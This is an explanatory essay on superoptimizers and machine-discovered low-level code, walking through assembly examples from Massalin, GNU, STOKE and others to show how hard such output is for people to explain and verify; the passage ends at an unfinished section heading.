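# Can people read superoptimized code and machine-discovered low-level algorithms?

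## What superoptimizers do and what it means to explain their output

A superoptimizer is a program that searches for the shortest or fastest sequence of machine instructions that computes a given function. The idea goes back to Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987). An ordinary compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, optimizes code by applying a fixed set of improvements that its developers wrote beforehand. A superoptimizer instead generates many candidate programs, discards those that compute the wrong thing, and keeps the shortest or fastest of the rest. *Blockchain Superoptimizer* (2020) requires the new program to be equivalent to the existing one (the target program) and to minimize a chosen cost function. Newer AI systems such as DeepMind's AlphaDev have much the same goal and use a neural network to guide the search.

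Superoptimizer output often looks strange to programmers. Massalin described many of the results as "convoluted bit-fiddling". John Regehr, a computer scientist at the University of Utah who works on a superoptimizer called Souper, told compiler developers in *some superoptimizer results* (2015) that its output "can be really hard to understand". Those developers have to decide whether to trust, ship and maintain such code, so it matters how much work it takes to explain and whether that work increases as the programs grow.

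### Machine code in two instructions

A processor executes instructions, each a small operation such as an addition or a copy. Most instructions act on registers, a handful of named slots inside the processor that each hold one number of fixed width, typically 32 or 64 bits. The processor also has flags, single bits that record something about a recent operation. The carry flag, for example, records whether an addition carried a 1 out of the register's leftmost bit.

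Granlund and Kenner (1992), in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*, asked their superoptimizer for code that produces 1 if register r3 holds zero, and 0 otherwise. For IBM's RS/6000 processor it found exactly one two-instruction answer:

```
sfi r4, r3, 0     r4 = (r3 with every bit flipped) + 1; set carry
ae  r5, r4, r3    r5 = r4 + r3 + carry
```

Flipping every bit of a number and adding 1 gives its negative in the arithmetic that processors use, so r4 ends up holding −r3. In an example shortened to 8 bits, if r3 is 5, or 00000101, the flipped bits are 11111010, and adding 1 gives 11111011 with no carry. If r3 is 0, the flipped bits are 11111111, and adding 1 gives 00000000 with a carry out of the leftmost bit. Zero is the only input that produces this carry. The second instruction adds r4, r3 and the carry. Since r4 and r3 cancel, the result is the carry.

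Most programmers would have used a comparison and a conditional jump here, so that the program goes to one place in the code if the number is zero and otherwise carries on. Such a jump can slow the program down, because modern processors start work on later instructions before earlier ones have finished. *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (2015) explains that the processor has to predict which way the program will go at a conditional jump, and that a wrong prediction forces it to discard that work and start again. Granlund and Kenner cite a warning from the manufacturer of the Alpha processor that one wrong prediction could delay the program by ten cycles.

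A faster tool for small decisions is the conditional move, an instruction that copies one register into another if a condition holds and otherwise does nothing. It takes the same number of cycles either way, according to *Engineering Faster Sorters for Small Sets of Items* (2020). Carry tricks and conditional moves make it possible to write decisions as straight-line code, which has no loops or jumps, so every instruction runs once and in order. Most of the programs that superoptimizers find are straight-line code.

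### The search loop

Superoptimizers search in very different ways, but nearly all of them repeatedly propose a program, run it on some sample inputs, check whether it is equivalent to the target program, and score its length or speed.

Massalin's superoptimizer proposed candidates by brute force. It generated every combination of the allowed instructions of length one, then of length two, and so on. Cox (2008), in the blog post *Superoptimizer*, says the method works "by sheer dumb luck". The number of candidates grows very quickly with length. The documentation for the GNU superoptimizer, which Granlund and Kenner built, puts the practical limit at about five instructions in most cases; the longest sequence it ever produced had seven and took several weeks.

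Later tools are more selective about which programs they try. STOKE, a superoptimizer from Stanford, makes random changes to a single program. It always accepts a change that improves the program's score, and sometimes accepts one that worsens it, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a program that no single change would improve. AlphaDev builds a program one instruction at a time, using a neural network to predict which next instruction is promising.

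Superoptimizers test programs on sample inputs before trying to prove them correct, because proofs are slow. Massalin's first version compared programs as logical formulas and checked about 40 a second. Running them on a few well-chosen numbers instead raised this to 50,000 a second. When the task was to find the sign of a number, the first three test values were −1000, 0 and 456, which eliminate any program that always gives the same answer. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012), which introduced STOKE, reports the same problem with its proof tool, which managed fewer than 100 checks a second. Tests can also measure how close a wrong answer is to the right one. STOKE counts how many output bits are wrong, so a program that returns 0111 when the right answer is 0110 scores better than one that returns 1001.

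A program can pass the tests and still be wrong, so it then needs an equivalence check, which tests or proves that two programs give the same outputs for the same inputs. Massalin did this by reading the programs that passed, and the GNU documentation warns that a sequence has a very small chance of being wrong. Souper, which works on code inside the widely used LLVM compiler, uses a solver, a program that decides whether any values can make a logical formula true. The formula in effect states that some input makes the old and new code give different outputs. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the replacement is valid, and Souper then estimates whether it takes fewer cycles, as *PrediPrune* (2025) describes.

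That leaves the score. Schkufza and colleagues write theirs as a sum, where T is the target program and R is the proposed rewrite:

cost(R; T) = eq(R; T) + perf(R; T)

The first term is zero when the two programs are equivalent. The second measures performance, which the paper lists as something that could be code size, expected runtime, disk accesses, power consumption, "or any other measure of resource usage". The list does not mention the time a person needs to read the result. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) defines AlphaDev's reward in a similar way, combining correctness with length or measured speed.

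In principle someone could add a third term for readability, but the search would have to compute it for each of a huge number of proposals, and there is no agreed formula for the readability of machine code. Without such a term, a clear program and a baffling one of the same length score the same. Granlund and Kenner's tool found six two-instruction ways to test whether a number is at least zero. One of them is easy to follow: it shifts the sign bit down to the last position and flips it. If a tool stops at its first answer, the search order determines whether the user gets that version.

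### Comparators and a three-input sorting network

Sorting is the standard test case for this kind of search, partly because the conventional solution is so tidy. Its building block is the comparator, an operation that puts two values in order. On the common x86 processors it takes four instructions, here in the form given by Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*:

```
mov   rdi, rax    copy rax into the spare register rdi
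cmp   rbx, rax    compare rbx with rax
cmovl rax, rbx    if rbx was less, put it into rax
cmovl rbx, rdi    if rbx was less, put the old rax into rbx
```

The copy has to come first, because the third line may overwrite rax. Afterwards the smaller value is in rax and the larger in rbx.

A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators that sorts any input of a given length. For three values in rax, rbx and rcx, three comparators are enough, applied first to rax and rbx, then to rax and rcx, then to rbx and rcx. Starting from (9, 8, 7), the registers become (8, 9, 7), then (7, 9, 8), then (7, 8, 9). This always works because the first two comparators bring the smallest value into rax and the last one orders the other two.

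That makes twelve instructions. Ullrich and Hack's search found a sorting kernel that does the same job in eleven. A sorting kernel is a short branch-free program that sorts a fixed number of values. In the table, a, b and c are the starting values of rax, rbx and rcx.

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `mov rdi, rax` | rdi = a |
| `cmp rcx, rdi` | compare c with a |
| `cmovl rdi, rcx` | rdi = smaller of a and c |
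| `cmovl rcx, rax` | rcx = larger of a and c |
| `cmp rbx, rcx` | compare b with the larger of a and c |
| `mov rax, rbx` | rax = b |
| `cmovg rbx, rcx` | rbx = smaller of the two values just compared |
| `cmovg rcx, rax` | rcx = largest of all three |
| `cmp rax, rdi` | compare b with the smaller of a and c |
| `cmovl rbx, rdi` | if b is less, rbx = smaller of a and c |
| `cmovg rax, rdi` | if b is greater, rax = smaller of a and c |

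The first eight instructions are two comparators, slightly shuffled. The last three are something else, and a comparator's worth of copying has gone missing.

### Three levels of explanation

The table is a line-by-line trace that shows what each instruction does to the registers. A trace is the weakest kind of explanation and the easiest to produce. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) lists a 14-instruction program for sorting three numbers, with an equivalent line of C beside each instruction. Anyone who knows C can follow every step and still not know why the numbers come out sorted.

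A correctness argument explains why the eleven-instruction kernel works. Let m be the smaller of a and c, and M the larger. After eight instructions the largest value is in rcx, and the kernel still has to order m against the smaller of b and M. A normal comparator would make a fresh copy and compare those two values, but the kernel compares m with b, since rax still holds a copy of b from the previous step. The result is the same because m is never greater than M, so b is less than m exactly when the smaller of b and M is less than m. If b is less than m, then b is the smallest value and is already in rax, and m moves into rbx, the middle register. If b is greater, m moves into rax, and rbx already holds the middle value. If they are equal, nothing needs to move.

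With that argument, the kernel becomes legible, meaning that a competent reader can say why it works and predict the effect of a change. For example, a maintainer can safely overwrite rdi between comparators in the twelve-instruction version, where it is scratch space, but the same edit to the kernel would destroy m.

The strongest explanation is a general rule that also predicts where the same saving works in other programs. Granlund and Kenner found a small rule of this kind by reading their superoptimizer's output. They had instruction sequences for 16 kinds of comparison, and noticed that almost every comparison had a sequence ending in an add or a subtract. They thought this last instruction might be able to add the comparison's result to another number without an extra instruction. They searched again for code that did both the comparison and the addition, and found that including the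 addition lengthened the sequence in only two of the 16 cases and shortened it in two others.

Compiler developers want rules like this because a rewrite that works for one set of constants will rarely come up again. In *Hydra*, Mukherjee and Regehr (2024) took specific rewrites that Souper had found and applied them to a standard set of benchmark programs. The ten most frequently used rewrites fired 18,695 times in total. After their tool generalized the rewrites, the top ten matched 442,860 times.

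None of these levels follows from a proof that the code is correct. Ullrich and Hack's kernel contains no constants and only compares its inputs with each other, so testing it on all six orderings of 1, 2 and 3 is enough to check it for every possible input. A script can run those tests instantly, but they don't explain what happened to the missing copy. Structure does reduce the number of tests needed, though. A network of intact comparators can be verified using only zeros and ones, which means 64 cases for six inputs. Once the search has broken up the comparators, that shortcut no longer works, and the checker has to try all 720 orderings.

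*Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies peephole rules, which compilers use to replace one short instruction pattern with a better one. One rewrite proposed for LLVM applies to code that takes a number V between 0 and 63, computes −V in a 64-bit register, shifts a copy of it right by 8 places, and combines the two with a bitwise OR. The result is all ones if V is nonzero and all zeros otherwise, so a simple test of whether V is zero can replace the whole calculation. A solver can confirm this for every input, but an LLVM maintainer wrote, "I don't know how to generalize this specific fold."

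The reason is fairly simple once found. For any V from 1 to 63, −V has ones everywhere except possibly in its lowest six bits. Shifting a copy to the right moves ones into those six positions, so ORing it with the original gives all ones. Any shift from 6 to 58 works, not just 8. Liao and colleagues found a general rule of this sort with a pipeline in which a language model proposes broader versions of a rewrite and a solver checks them. They posted the rule in the discussion thread, and a maintainer acknowledged that it was correct and general. The pipeline generalized 90 of the 102 rewrites they tried.

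This also means that a general rule can now come without an argument for why it is correct. The rule for the shift example has three conditions on the constants, and a developer could rely on the solver's result and install the rule without knowing why the shift must be at least six.

### Measuring the effort

Explanation effort is the time, people and pages needed to reach one of these levels. It has no standard unit, and the available measures are all somewhat crude.

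Publication dates are the easiest evidence to get of how long it took to explain a program. Mankowitz and colleagues published AlphaDev's sorting programs on 7 June 2023, and Neri's commented listings followed in July. The work therefore took at most a few weeks, but Neri may have spent two evenings on it or the whole month. Another measure is the length of the explanation. Massalin explained a four-instruction program in a single paragraph, but length depends heavily on how much the author assumes the reader knows. When machine-found code goes into a public compiler or library, the number of review comments gives some idea of how much convincing the maintainers needed, although many comments are about formatting and test coverage.

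The length of the rule that someone eventually finds is probably the closest measure of how difficult the code itself is. Longer rules seem to be harder for at least one automatic tool. Liao and colleagues report that Hydra typically fails when a rule needs more than two conditions joined. It produced nothing for the shift rule, which needs three.

Hours of human work would be the best measure, but they were recorded in few cases. Massalin reports that a 12-instruction program took several hours of computer time, and Mankowitz and colleagues report that training AlphaDev took up to two days. The AlphaDev team also reverse-engineered the machine's sorting routines into C++, but the paper does not report how long that took. Mukherjee and Regehr report that getting Hydra to handle rules that hold for numbers of any bit width took about a year of human work, but that time went into building a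 tool and can't be converted into hours per rewrite.

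## Case reports by tool authors: Massalin's superoptimizer and STOKE

The people who built the tools were the first to explain superoptimized code. They knew what each program had to compute and which instructions the search could use, so explaining the code was easier for them than for a maintainer who comes across it years later. They also published the programs, so anyone can check how much of the code their explanations cover.

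### The sign of a number in four instructions

Massalin begins with signum, a function that returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. The C compiler on a Sun-3 workstation needed nine instructions for it. By Massalin's estimate, most programmers would need eight, including conditional jumps, and clever ones six. The superoptimizer found a version for the Motorola 68020 processor with four instructions and no jumps:

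```
add.l  d0, d0    d0 = d0 + d0; set carry
subx.l d1, d1    d1 = d1 - d1 - carry; set carry
negx.l d0        d0 = 0 - d0 - carry; set carry
addx.l d1, d1    d1 = d1 + d1 + carry
```

The input x starts in d0 and the answer ends up in d1. In a subtraction, the carry flag becomes 1 if the processor has to borrow. Here is what happens to three inputs:

| After | x = −5 | x = 0 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
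| `add` | d0 = −10, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = 10, carry 0 |
| `subx` | d1 = −1, carry 1 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = 0, carry 0 |
| `negx` | d0 = 9, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = −10, carry 1 |
| `addx` | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

Doubling a number moves its leftmost bit into the carry flag, and that bit is 1 only for negative numbers. The second instruction subtracts both d1 and the carry from d1, which leaves minus the carry, so d1 is −1 for a negative x and 0 otherwise. The third instruction is needed only for its carry, which is 1 unless x is zero. The last one doubles d1 and adds that carry.

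Massalin called the logic "really convoluted" and then explained it in one paragraph, going through the three cases much as above. The paragraph is a correctness argument, but it skips a detail. According to that explanation, `negx` sets the carry exactly when d0 was nonzero. But d0 holds 2x by then, and for the most negative 32-bit number, −2,147,483,648, doubling overflows and leaves zero. The program still works because `negx` also subtracts the old carry, which forces a borrow. With an ordinary `neg` instead, the program would return −2 for this input and the right answer for the other 4,294,967,295.

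The `neg` version would also have passed the tests Massalin describes, which covered a few hand-picked values and then every integer from −1,024 to 1,024, so Massalin had to catch errors like this by checking the programs manually. Massalin calls this check "not difficult", since the programs had about 4 to 13 instructions, and reports no incorrect program up to that point. But the one-paragraph explanation would not have warned a maintainer against changing `negx` to `neg`.

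### Tricks that come up again

Massalin thought the recurring patterns in the programs were more interesting than the programs themselves. One pattern is the pair of instructions at the start of signum, which double a number and then subtract a register from itself with the carry. The same pair appears in the absolute-value program, where it produces −1 for a negative number and 0 otherwise. The next two instructions use that result to flip the bits and add 1 only if the number is negative.

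The program for the smaller of two unsigned numbers, X in d0 and Y in d1, uses a close relative:

```
sub.l  d1, d0    d0 = X - Y; carry = 1 if Y > X
subx.l d2, d2    d2 = all ones if Y > X, otherwise 0
and.l  d2, d0    d0 = X - Y if Y > X, otherwise 0
add.l  d1, d0    d0 = X if Y > X, otherwise Y
```

The value in d2 works as a mask. A bitwise AND with it keeps a number if the mask is all ones and gives zero if the mask is zero. To get the larger number, the superoptimizer changed the AND to an OR and the final addition to an addition with carry. If Y is larger, the OR produces all ones, which is −1, and adding Y and the carry gives −1 + Y + 1, or Y. Otherwise the OR leaves X − Y unchanged, and adding Y gives X. A six-instruction program produces both the minimum and the maximum, which makes it a comparator without conditional moves.

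Someone who understands the mask can read all of these quickly. The trick also works on other processors. Granlund and Kenner's tables for the RS/6000 use it repeatedly, with an instruction that subtracts a register from itself and brings in the carry. The trick is a general rule in the sense used here, though a modest one. Massalin planned to compile a list of such idioms that programmers could chain together into optimal or near-optimal code.

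Some of the strange instructions had no clever reason behind them for a reader to find. An early version of Granlund and Kenner's tool produced several sequences with an AND that cleared every bit of a register except the sign bit. The later instructions ignored the sign bit, so the program could have just set the register to zero. The tool never tried this because its list of operations didn't include loading a constant.

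Reading the output can also show that the search missed a shorter program, since its result is the shortest only among programs built from the instructions it tried. Massalin's superoptimizer multiplied a number by 625 in seven instructions, passing through 4, 5, 40, 39 and 624 times the number on the way. Granlund and Kenner noticed that 625 is 5 × 5 × 5 × 5, and that the 68020's address-calculation instruction, `lea`, can multiply by 5. Four of those and two copies make a six-instruction program that is also much easier to explain.

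Massalin's comments on the division-by-ten program don't fully explain why it works. The program handles numbers from 0 to 99 correctly, using seven shifts, additions and copies. The comments give each intermediate result as a multiple of the input x, written in binary. The last is 0.0001101 times x, or 13/128 of x, which is close to a tenth. But 13/128 of 69 is slightly more than 7, so rounding it down gives 7 when the right answer is 6. The result is also one too high for 79, 89 and 99.

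The program nevertheless gets all hundred inputs right, because it rounds down at every shift. For 69 it computes 34 instead of the exact 34.5, then 21 instead of 21.5. It finishes with 55/8, which rounds down to 6. The comments describe the idea correctly but omit the rounding that makes the program correct. The simplest way to check the program is to run all hundred inputs.

### An 18-instruction converter

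The longest program in Massalin's paper converts binary-coded decimal, which stores each decimal digit in four bits, to ordinary binary. The number 47 is stored as 0100 0111, or 0x47 in hexadecimal, but those bits represent 4 × 16 + 7 = 71 in ordinary binary.

The obvious method is to separate the digits, multiply the first by ten and add the second. The superoptimizer's two-digit version has six instructions and no multiplication. If d is the input, it computes

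d − 3 × ((d AND 0xF0) / 8)

For 0x47, which is 71 in decimal, the AND keeps the first digit and gives 64. Dividing by 8 gives 8, three times that is 24, and 71 − 24 = 47. Massalin also gave the algebra. If the digits are H and L, then d is 16H + L, and subtracting 6H leaves 10H + L.

The eight-digit version is below. The scan of Massalin's paper is damaged at this point, but Torek (1988) reproduces the program cleanly in *ASPLOS*, a Usenet post about the paper.

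```
move.l d0, d1            first stage
and.l  #$F0F0F0F0, d1
lsr.l  #3, d1
sub.l  d1, d0
sub.l  d1, d0
sub.l  d1, d0
move.l d0, d1            second stage
and.l  #$FF00FF00, d1
lsr.l  #1, d1
sub.l  d1, d0
lsr.l  #2, d1
sub.l  d1, d0
lsr.l  #3, d1
add.l  d1, d0
move.l d0, d1            third stage
swap   d1
mulu   #$D8F0, d1
sub.l  d1, d0
```

The first six instructions are the two-digit program again with a wider mask, so they convert four pairs of digits at once. Massalin found this "most amazing". If the input is 12345678, the four bytes of the register hold 12, 34, 56 and 78 after these instructions.

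The second stage joins neighbouring pairs. The processor reads the bytes 12 and 34 together as 256 × 12 + 34, but the result should be 100 × 12 + 34. The program subtracts 128 × 12, then 32 × 12, and adds back 4 × 12, since 256 − 128 − 32 + 4 = 100. The same instructions turn 56 and 78 into 5678 in the other half of the register.

In the third stage the register holds 65,536 × 1234 + 5678. `swap` moves 1234 into the lower half of d1 and `mulu` multiplies it by 0xD8F0, which is 55,536. Subtracting the product leaves 10,000 × 1234 + 5678, or 12,345,678.

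All three stages follow one rule, which is more than Massalin's commentary claims for them. The left-hand group of digits counts for too much, because its place value is a power of 2 when it should be a power of 10, and the program subtracts the excess:

| Stage | Place value at the start | Place value needed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of digits | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| Groups of four | 256 | 100 | 156 |
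| All eight | 65,536 | 10,000 | 55,536 |

The rule also predicts a fourth stage. On a processor with 64-bit registers, sixteen digits would need one more multiplication, by 2³² − 10⁸.

This program is longer than signum but arguably easier to explain. Torek notes that the superoptimizer produced it "in three steps", and Massalin describes moving from two digits to four and then to eight. Splitting the search was probably unavoidable, because a 12-instruction search already took several hours. Massalin chose where to divide the task, and at each boundary the register holds something easy to describe, such as four two-digit numbers.

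The staging very likely helped keep the program legible. A search over all 18 instructions at once would not have been constrained to keep the boundaries between stages. Without such boundaries, one part of a program can depend on leftovers from another, as in the 11-instruction sorting kernel, where the last comparator depends on a copy left over from the previous one. But the second stage has eight instructions, and Massalin mentions no boundary within it, yet it's still easy to follow because it only adds and subtracts multiples of one number. Nobody has an unstaged version of the converter to compare, so it's hard to separate the effect of the staging from that of the simple arithmetic.

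Massalin recommended a similar division of labour for everyday use. The programmer keeps the "overall logical flow that makes a program maintainable" and uses the superoptimizer only for small pieces. Massalin wrote the C library's `printf` function in 500 bytes this way, with help from a second optimization program.

### Same length, different difficulty

Henry Warren, who wrote a well-known collection of bit-manipulation tricks called *Hacker's Delight*, also built a small superoptimizer named Aha! Its manual, *A Hacker's Assistant* (2008), puts the practical limit at four instructions for most machines. Aha! prints each result twice, once as instructions and once as a formula. One of its programs for absolute value is

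((x >> 30) | 1) * x

Here `>>` shifts the bits right while keeping the sign, and `|` is a bitwise OR. The shift gives 0 or 1 for a number that isn't negative, and −1 or −2 for one that is. The OR turns these into 1 and −1, and multiplying by 1 keeps the number's sign while multiplying by −1 flips it. A programmer would probably have shifted by 31, which gives 0 or −1, and Aha! lists that version next. The 30 has no significance, but a reader can't know that before working out what the OR does.

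A more interesting test was to swap the two lowest bits of a number. The straightforward code takes seven instructions and the method in *Hacker's Delight* takes six. Aha! found 20 four-instruction programs in 101 seconds, many of them trivial variations. The manual prints two of them with no argument for why they work:

```
(3 >> ((x + 3) & 2)) ^ x
((x << 30) / ((x << 30) - 1)) + x
```

The first isn't too hard to follow. If the two bits are equal, swapping them changes nothing. If they differ, swapping them is the same as flipping both, which is an exclusive OR (`^`) with 3. The expression `(x + 3) & 2` is 2 when the bits are equal and 0 when they differ, so shifting 3 right by that amount gives 0 or 3, respectively. The only drawback is that most processors need an extra instruction to load the 3 before shifting it.

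The second one is horrible. Shifting left by 30 keeps only the two lowest bits and moves them to the top of the register, so four cases cover every input:

| Lowest bits of x | x << 30 | Minus 1 | Quotient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | −1 | 0 | x |
| 01 | 2³⁰ | 2³⁰ − 1 | 1 | x + 1 |
| 10 | −2³¹ | 2³¹ − 1 | −1 | x − 1 |
| 11 | −2³⁰ | −2³⁰ − 1 | 0 | x |

Adding 1 turns 01 into 10, and subtracting 1 turns 10 back into 01. In the third row, subtracting 1 from the most negative number has to wrap round to the largest positive one. The division also has to discard the fraction, so that a quotient just below −1 becomes −1 and one just below 1 becomes 0. Both programs compute the same function in four instructions, so length can't be the reason one is so much harder to explain.

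Formulas help, but Warren couldn't see a good way to write them for programs that use the carry flag, which Aha! leaves out. In the manual, he considers special plus signs for additions that set or read the carry, but calls the idea "a little gross and pretty ugly" because a reader still couldn't tell which operation a carry came from. The GNU superoptimizer does something similar. By default it prints pseudo-code meant for people, and its documentation explains suffixes such as `_ci`, which marks an operation that reads the carry. In signum, that suffix would show that `negx` uses the carry, but not that its value originates in the doubling of x two instructions earlier, a connection the program relies on to handle the most negative input.

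None of this affected which sequences went into the GNU C compiler. Ease of reading wasn't one of Granlund and Kenner's criteria. When several sequences were equally short, they preferred the ones that accepted constants as operands, needed fewer scratch registers, and could put the output in the same register as an input.

### How STOKE finds a different algorithm

STOKE can handle longer programs because it doesn't try every possible program. Schkufza and colleagues give it up to 50 instruction slots, some of them empty, and it makes four kinds of random edit. It can change an instruction's operation, change one of its operands, swap two instructions, or replace an instruction with a random one or an empty slot. About half of the edits change an operand.

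If an edit raises the program's cost by Δ, STOKE accepts it with probability exp(−βΔ), where β is 0.1 in these experiments. It accepts an increase of 10, equivalent to ten more wrong bits, about 37% of the time, and an increase of 50 less than 1% of the time. A correct value in the wrong register gets only a small penalty, so STOKE can find code that computes a useful value before it finds the right register for it.

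The first version of STOKE started from compiled code and usually ended up with roughly what gcc, the GNU C compiler, produces at its highest optimization setting. Schkufza and colleagues explain that an ordinary compiler makes small changes, such as deleting an instruction or replacing a multiplication, and the program still works after each one. The best expert code can use a different algorithm, which such changes can't produce. To reach it, STOKE would have had to build the new program beside the old one, making the combined code worse with each step, and then delete the old one.

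They therefore split the search into two phases. The synthesis phase starts from random instructions and searches only for a correct program. The optimization phase then starts from correct programs and makes them faster. Each phase ran for up to 30 minutes on a cluster of 40 dual-core machines.

This makes the result harder to explain. A reader can follow a compiler's changes from the source one at a time and justify each step separately. A program developed from random instructions has no such history, so a reader has to understand it as a whole.

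But the search may also favour programs that divide easily into parts. Schkufza and colleagues found that synthesis works when STOKE can discover a correct program in pieces, with each piece getting some of the output bits right. Synthesis failed on three of their benchmarks, where a trivial wrong program gets nearly all the bits right. One of these was rounding a number up to the next power of 2. The answer has a single 1 bit, so a program that always returns zero is wrong by only one bit per test, and its score doesn't guide the search toward a correct program.

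### Four multiplications become one

The main example in the STOKE paper is the inner step of Montgomery multiplication from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. Montgomery multiplication is a method for multiplying very large numbers in modular arithmetic. The inner step multiplies two 64-bit numbers, one of which arrives as two 32-bit halves, and adds two more 64-bit numbers to the product. The result can need 128 bits, so it goes into two registers.

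The version from gcc has 27 instructions and STOKE's has 11. STOKE's is 1.6 times faster, and slightly faster than the assembly code that experts wrote by hand for OpenSSL. In this listing the destination comes last:

```
shlq 32, rcx      move the upper half into position
mov  edx, edx     clear the top 32 bits of rdx
xorq rdx, rcx     join the two halves in rcx
movq rcx, rax     copy the joined number to rax
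mulq rsi          rdx:rax = rax * rsi
addq r8, rdi      add the two extra numbers
adcq 0, rdx       put any carry in the upper half
addq rdi, rax     add their sum to the product
adcq 0, rdx       put any carry in the upper half
movq rdx, r8      return the upper half
movq rax, rdi     return the lower half
```

gcc's version splits both numbers into 32-bit halves and does long multiplication, the way a child works out 47 × 36 as 40 × 30, 40 × 6, 7 × 30 and 7 × 6. That takes four multiplications, a conditional jump, and a lot of shifting and adding to combine the results. The processor already has an instruction, `mulq`, that multiplies two 64-bit numbers and returns all 128 bits. STOKE's program joins the halves and uses it.

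The argument that the 11 instructions are correct is short. The exclusive OR joins the halves safely because they occupy different bits. The final additions can't overflow 128 bits, because the largest possible result, (2⁶⁴ − 1)² + 2(2⁶⁴ − 1), is 2¹²⁸ − 1. The one odd line, `mov edx, edx`, appears to copy a register to itself. Schkufza and colleagues point out that writing to the lower half of a register has the side effect of clearing the upper half. Without this line, leftover bits could corrupt the joined number. The gcc listing contains the same line and another like it for `ecx`, so this isn't a machine invention either.

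The proof was harder for the solver than the argument is for a person. STOKE's solver had difficulty with two or more 64-bit multiplications, and some benchmarks had four, so the team had it treat multiplication as an unknown function that always gives the same output for the same inputs. That's enough when both programs multiply the same pairs of numbers. In this example they don't, and relating the four small products to the one large product requires the distributive law, (a + b)(c + d) = ac + ad + bc + bd. The solver can't assume that an unknown function obeys that law, so the paper's description doesn't fully account for the proof it reports. A later version of STOKE gave the solver a small set of axioms about multiplication.

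Several other successes came from finding one powerful instruction, so most of the explanation for them is already in the processor's manual. *Hacker's Delight* counts the 1s in a number with a long series of masks, shifts and additions, while newer x86 processors have a single instruction for it, `popcnt`. STOKE used `popcnt` to find whether a number has an odd count of 1s, and whether it's a power of 2. Bansal and Aiken (2006), in *Automatic Generation of Peephole Superoptimizers*, describe a program that adds up eight bytes with an instruction intended for comparing two groups of bytes. The instruction sums the absolute differences between the groups, so comparing a group with zeros gives the group's total.

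### Output that is plainer than the source

In one of STOKE's benchmarks, the machine's version is easier to understand than the human one. The function takes x and three values a, b and c, and moves x to the next value in the cycle, so a becomes b, b becomes c, and c becomes a. *Hacker's Delight* gives this expression for it:

```
((-(x == c)) & (a ^ c)) ^ ((-(x == a)) & (b ^ c)) ^ c
```

This is Massalin's mask again. Each comparison becomes all ones or zero, and the AND keeps or erases what follows. If x equals c, the expression reduces to a ^ c ^ c, which is a. Warren's book notes that conditional assignments would be more natural, and recommends the masks for processors that don't have conditional moves. Current x86 processors do have them, but gcc translated the expression literally into 15 instructions. STOKE found five:

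```
cmpl   edi, ecx    compare x with c
cmovel esi, ecx    if they are equal, ecx = a
xorl   edi, esi    esi = a ^ x, which is zero if x equals a
cmovel edx, ecx    if it is zero, ecx = b
movq   rcx, rax    return ecx
```

The register ecx starts with c, the right answer when x is b. The two conditional moves replace it with a or b in the other cases. The only trick is the exclusive OR, which is used as a comparison. Bansal and Aiken's tool made a similar change to code from gcc, using a conditional move in place of a mask that cleared a register. People had written the obscure code for speed, but on newer processors the simple version happened to be faster.

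Kowalewski (2022), in *Evaluating STOKE*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, reran this benchmark and got an even shorter program. The thesis calls it "a really efficient solution" and reports a 51% speed-up over gcc:

```
xorq  rax, rax    rax = 0
xchgl ecx, eax    swap them: eax = c, ecx = 0
xorq  rdx, rdx    rdx = 0
sarq  0x1, rdx    shift zero right by one place
```

This program returns c whatever x is. It's wrong whenever x equals a or c, except in coincidences such as two of the three values being equal. The last two instructions do nothing useful. A reader can find the mistake in about a minute by tracing the program line by line.

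Random testing is the likely cause. STOKE normally creates 32 test cases from random numbers, and the chance that a random 32-bit x equals a random a is about one in four billion, so c is the right answer in nearly every such test. Bansal and Aiken had warned about this 16 years earlier. Contrary to Massalin's experience, they found a number of rewrites that passed all their tests but failed an exact check. One reason they gave was that two computed values are almost never equal on random inputs.

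Kowalewski's array benchmark seems to have a similar problem. The function looks up three numbers in an array and combines them. STOKE's version does the same calculation with some pointless instructions added, then ends with a conditional move that depends on how many 1s are in the last byte of the array's memory address. The program as printed returns the right answer if that count is odd, but returns one of the array indices if it's even. Tests that all used the same array could easily miss this. The thesis reports a speed-up of at least 6% on this benchmark. In another of its experiments, on the travelling salesman problem, the rewritten code crashed, and Kowalewski concluded that passing STOKE's tests doesn't guarantee that code is safe.

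The original STOKE paper also has a puzzling listing. The benchmark multiplies four array elements by a number a and adds four elements from another array. gcc used 23 instructions and STOKE used seven, which process all four elements at once. The structure is very easy to follow, but the printed instructions for multiplying and adding, `pmullw` and `paddw`, work on 16-bit numbers, and the C source uses 32-bit integers. If a and an element are both 300 and the number to be added is 0, the C code gives 90,000 and the printed program gives 24,464. That could be a misprint, or the validator could have had the wrong description of these instructions. A proof is reliable only if its model of the processor is correct, and a reader who knows the instruction names might notice an error here that the solver missed.

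### A loop that STOKE could read only in part

The last example in the STOKE paper is a failure, but the code is very easy to read. The program doubles every number in a linked list, where each item holds a number and the address of the next item. STOKE couldn't process loops, so it optimized only the straight-line code inside the program's loop. The result doubles the number with a single shift and fetches the next address. On every pass through the loop, it then writes that address to memory and immediately reads it back. gcc's version keeps the address in a register and is faster.

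A reader who compares the two versions can see that the write should be removed. STOKE couldn't remove it because doing so is safe only if the next pass through the loop doesn't use the written value, and STOKE didn't analyze the next pass.

Bansal and Aiken's tool had earlier reached the same result on this benchmark, and their account of it is probably the clearest walkthrough in any of these papers. Their tool applies short replacement rules one after another, so they could list the steps, whereas STOKE's synthesis has no such steps. The walkthrough starts with nine instructions from gcc with optimization switched off. First, the tool replaces two loads from memory with values that are already in registers. Then it replaces four instructions that copy, load, double and store a number with one shift in memory. A few more replacements leave five instructions, where an ordinary optimizing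 compiler gets three. Each step involves only a few instructions, and a reader can check it without understanding the rest of the loop.

### Which examples the authors printed

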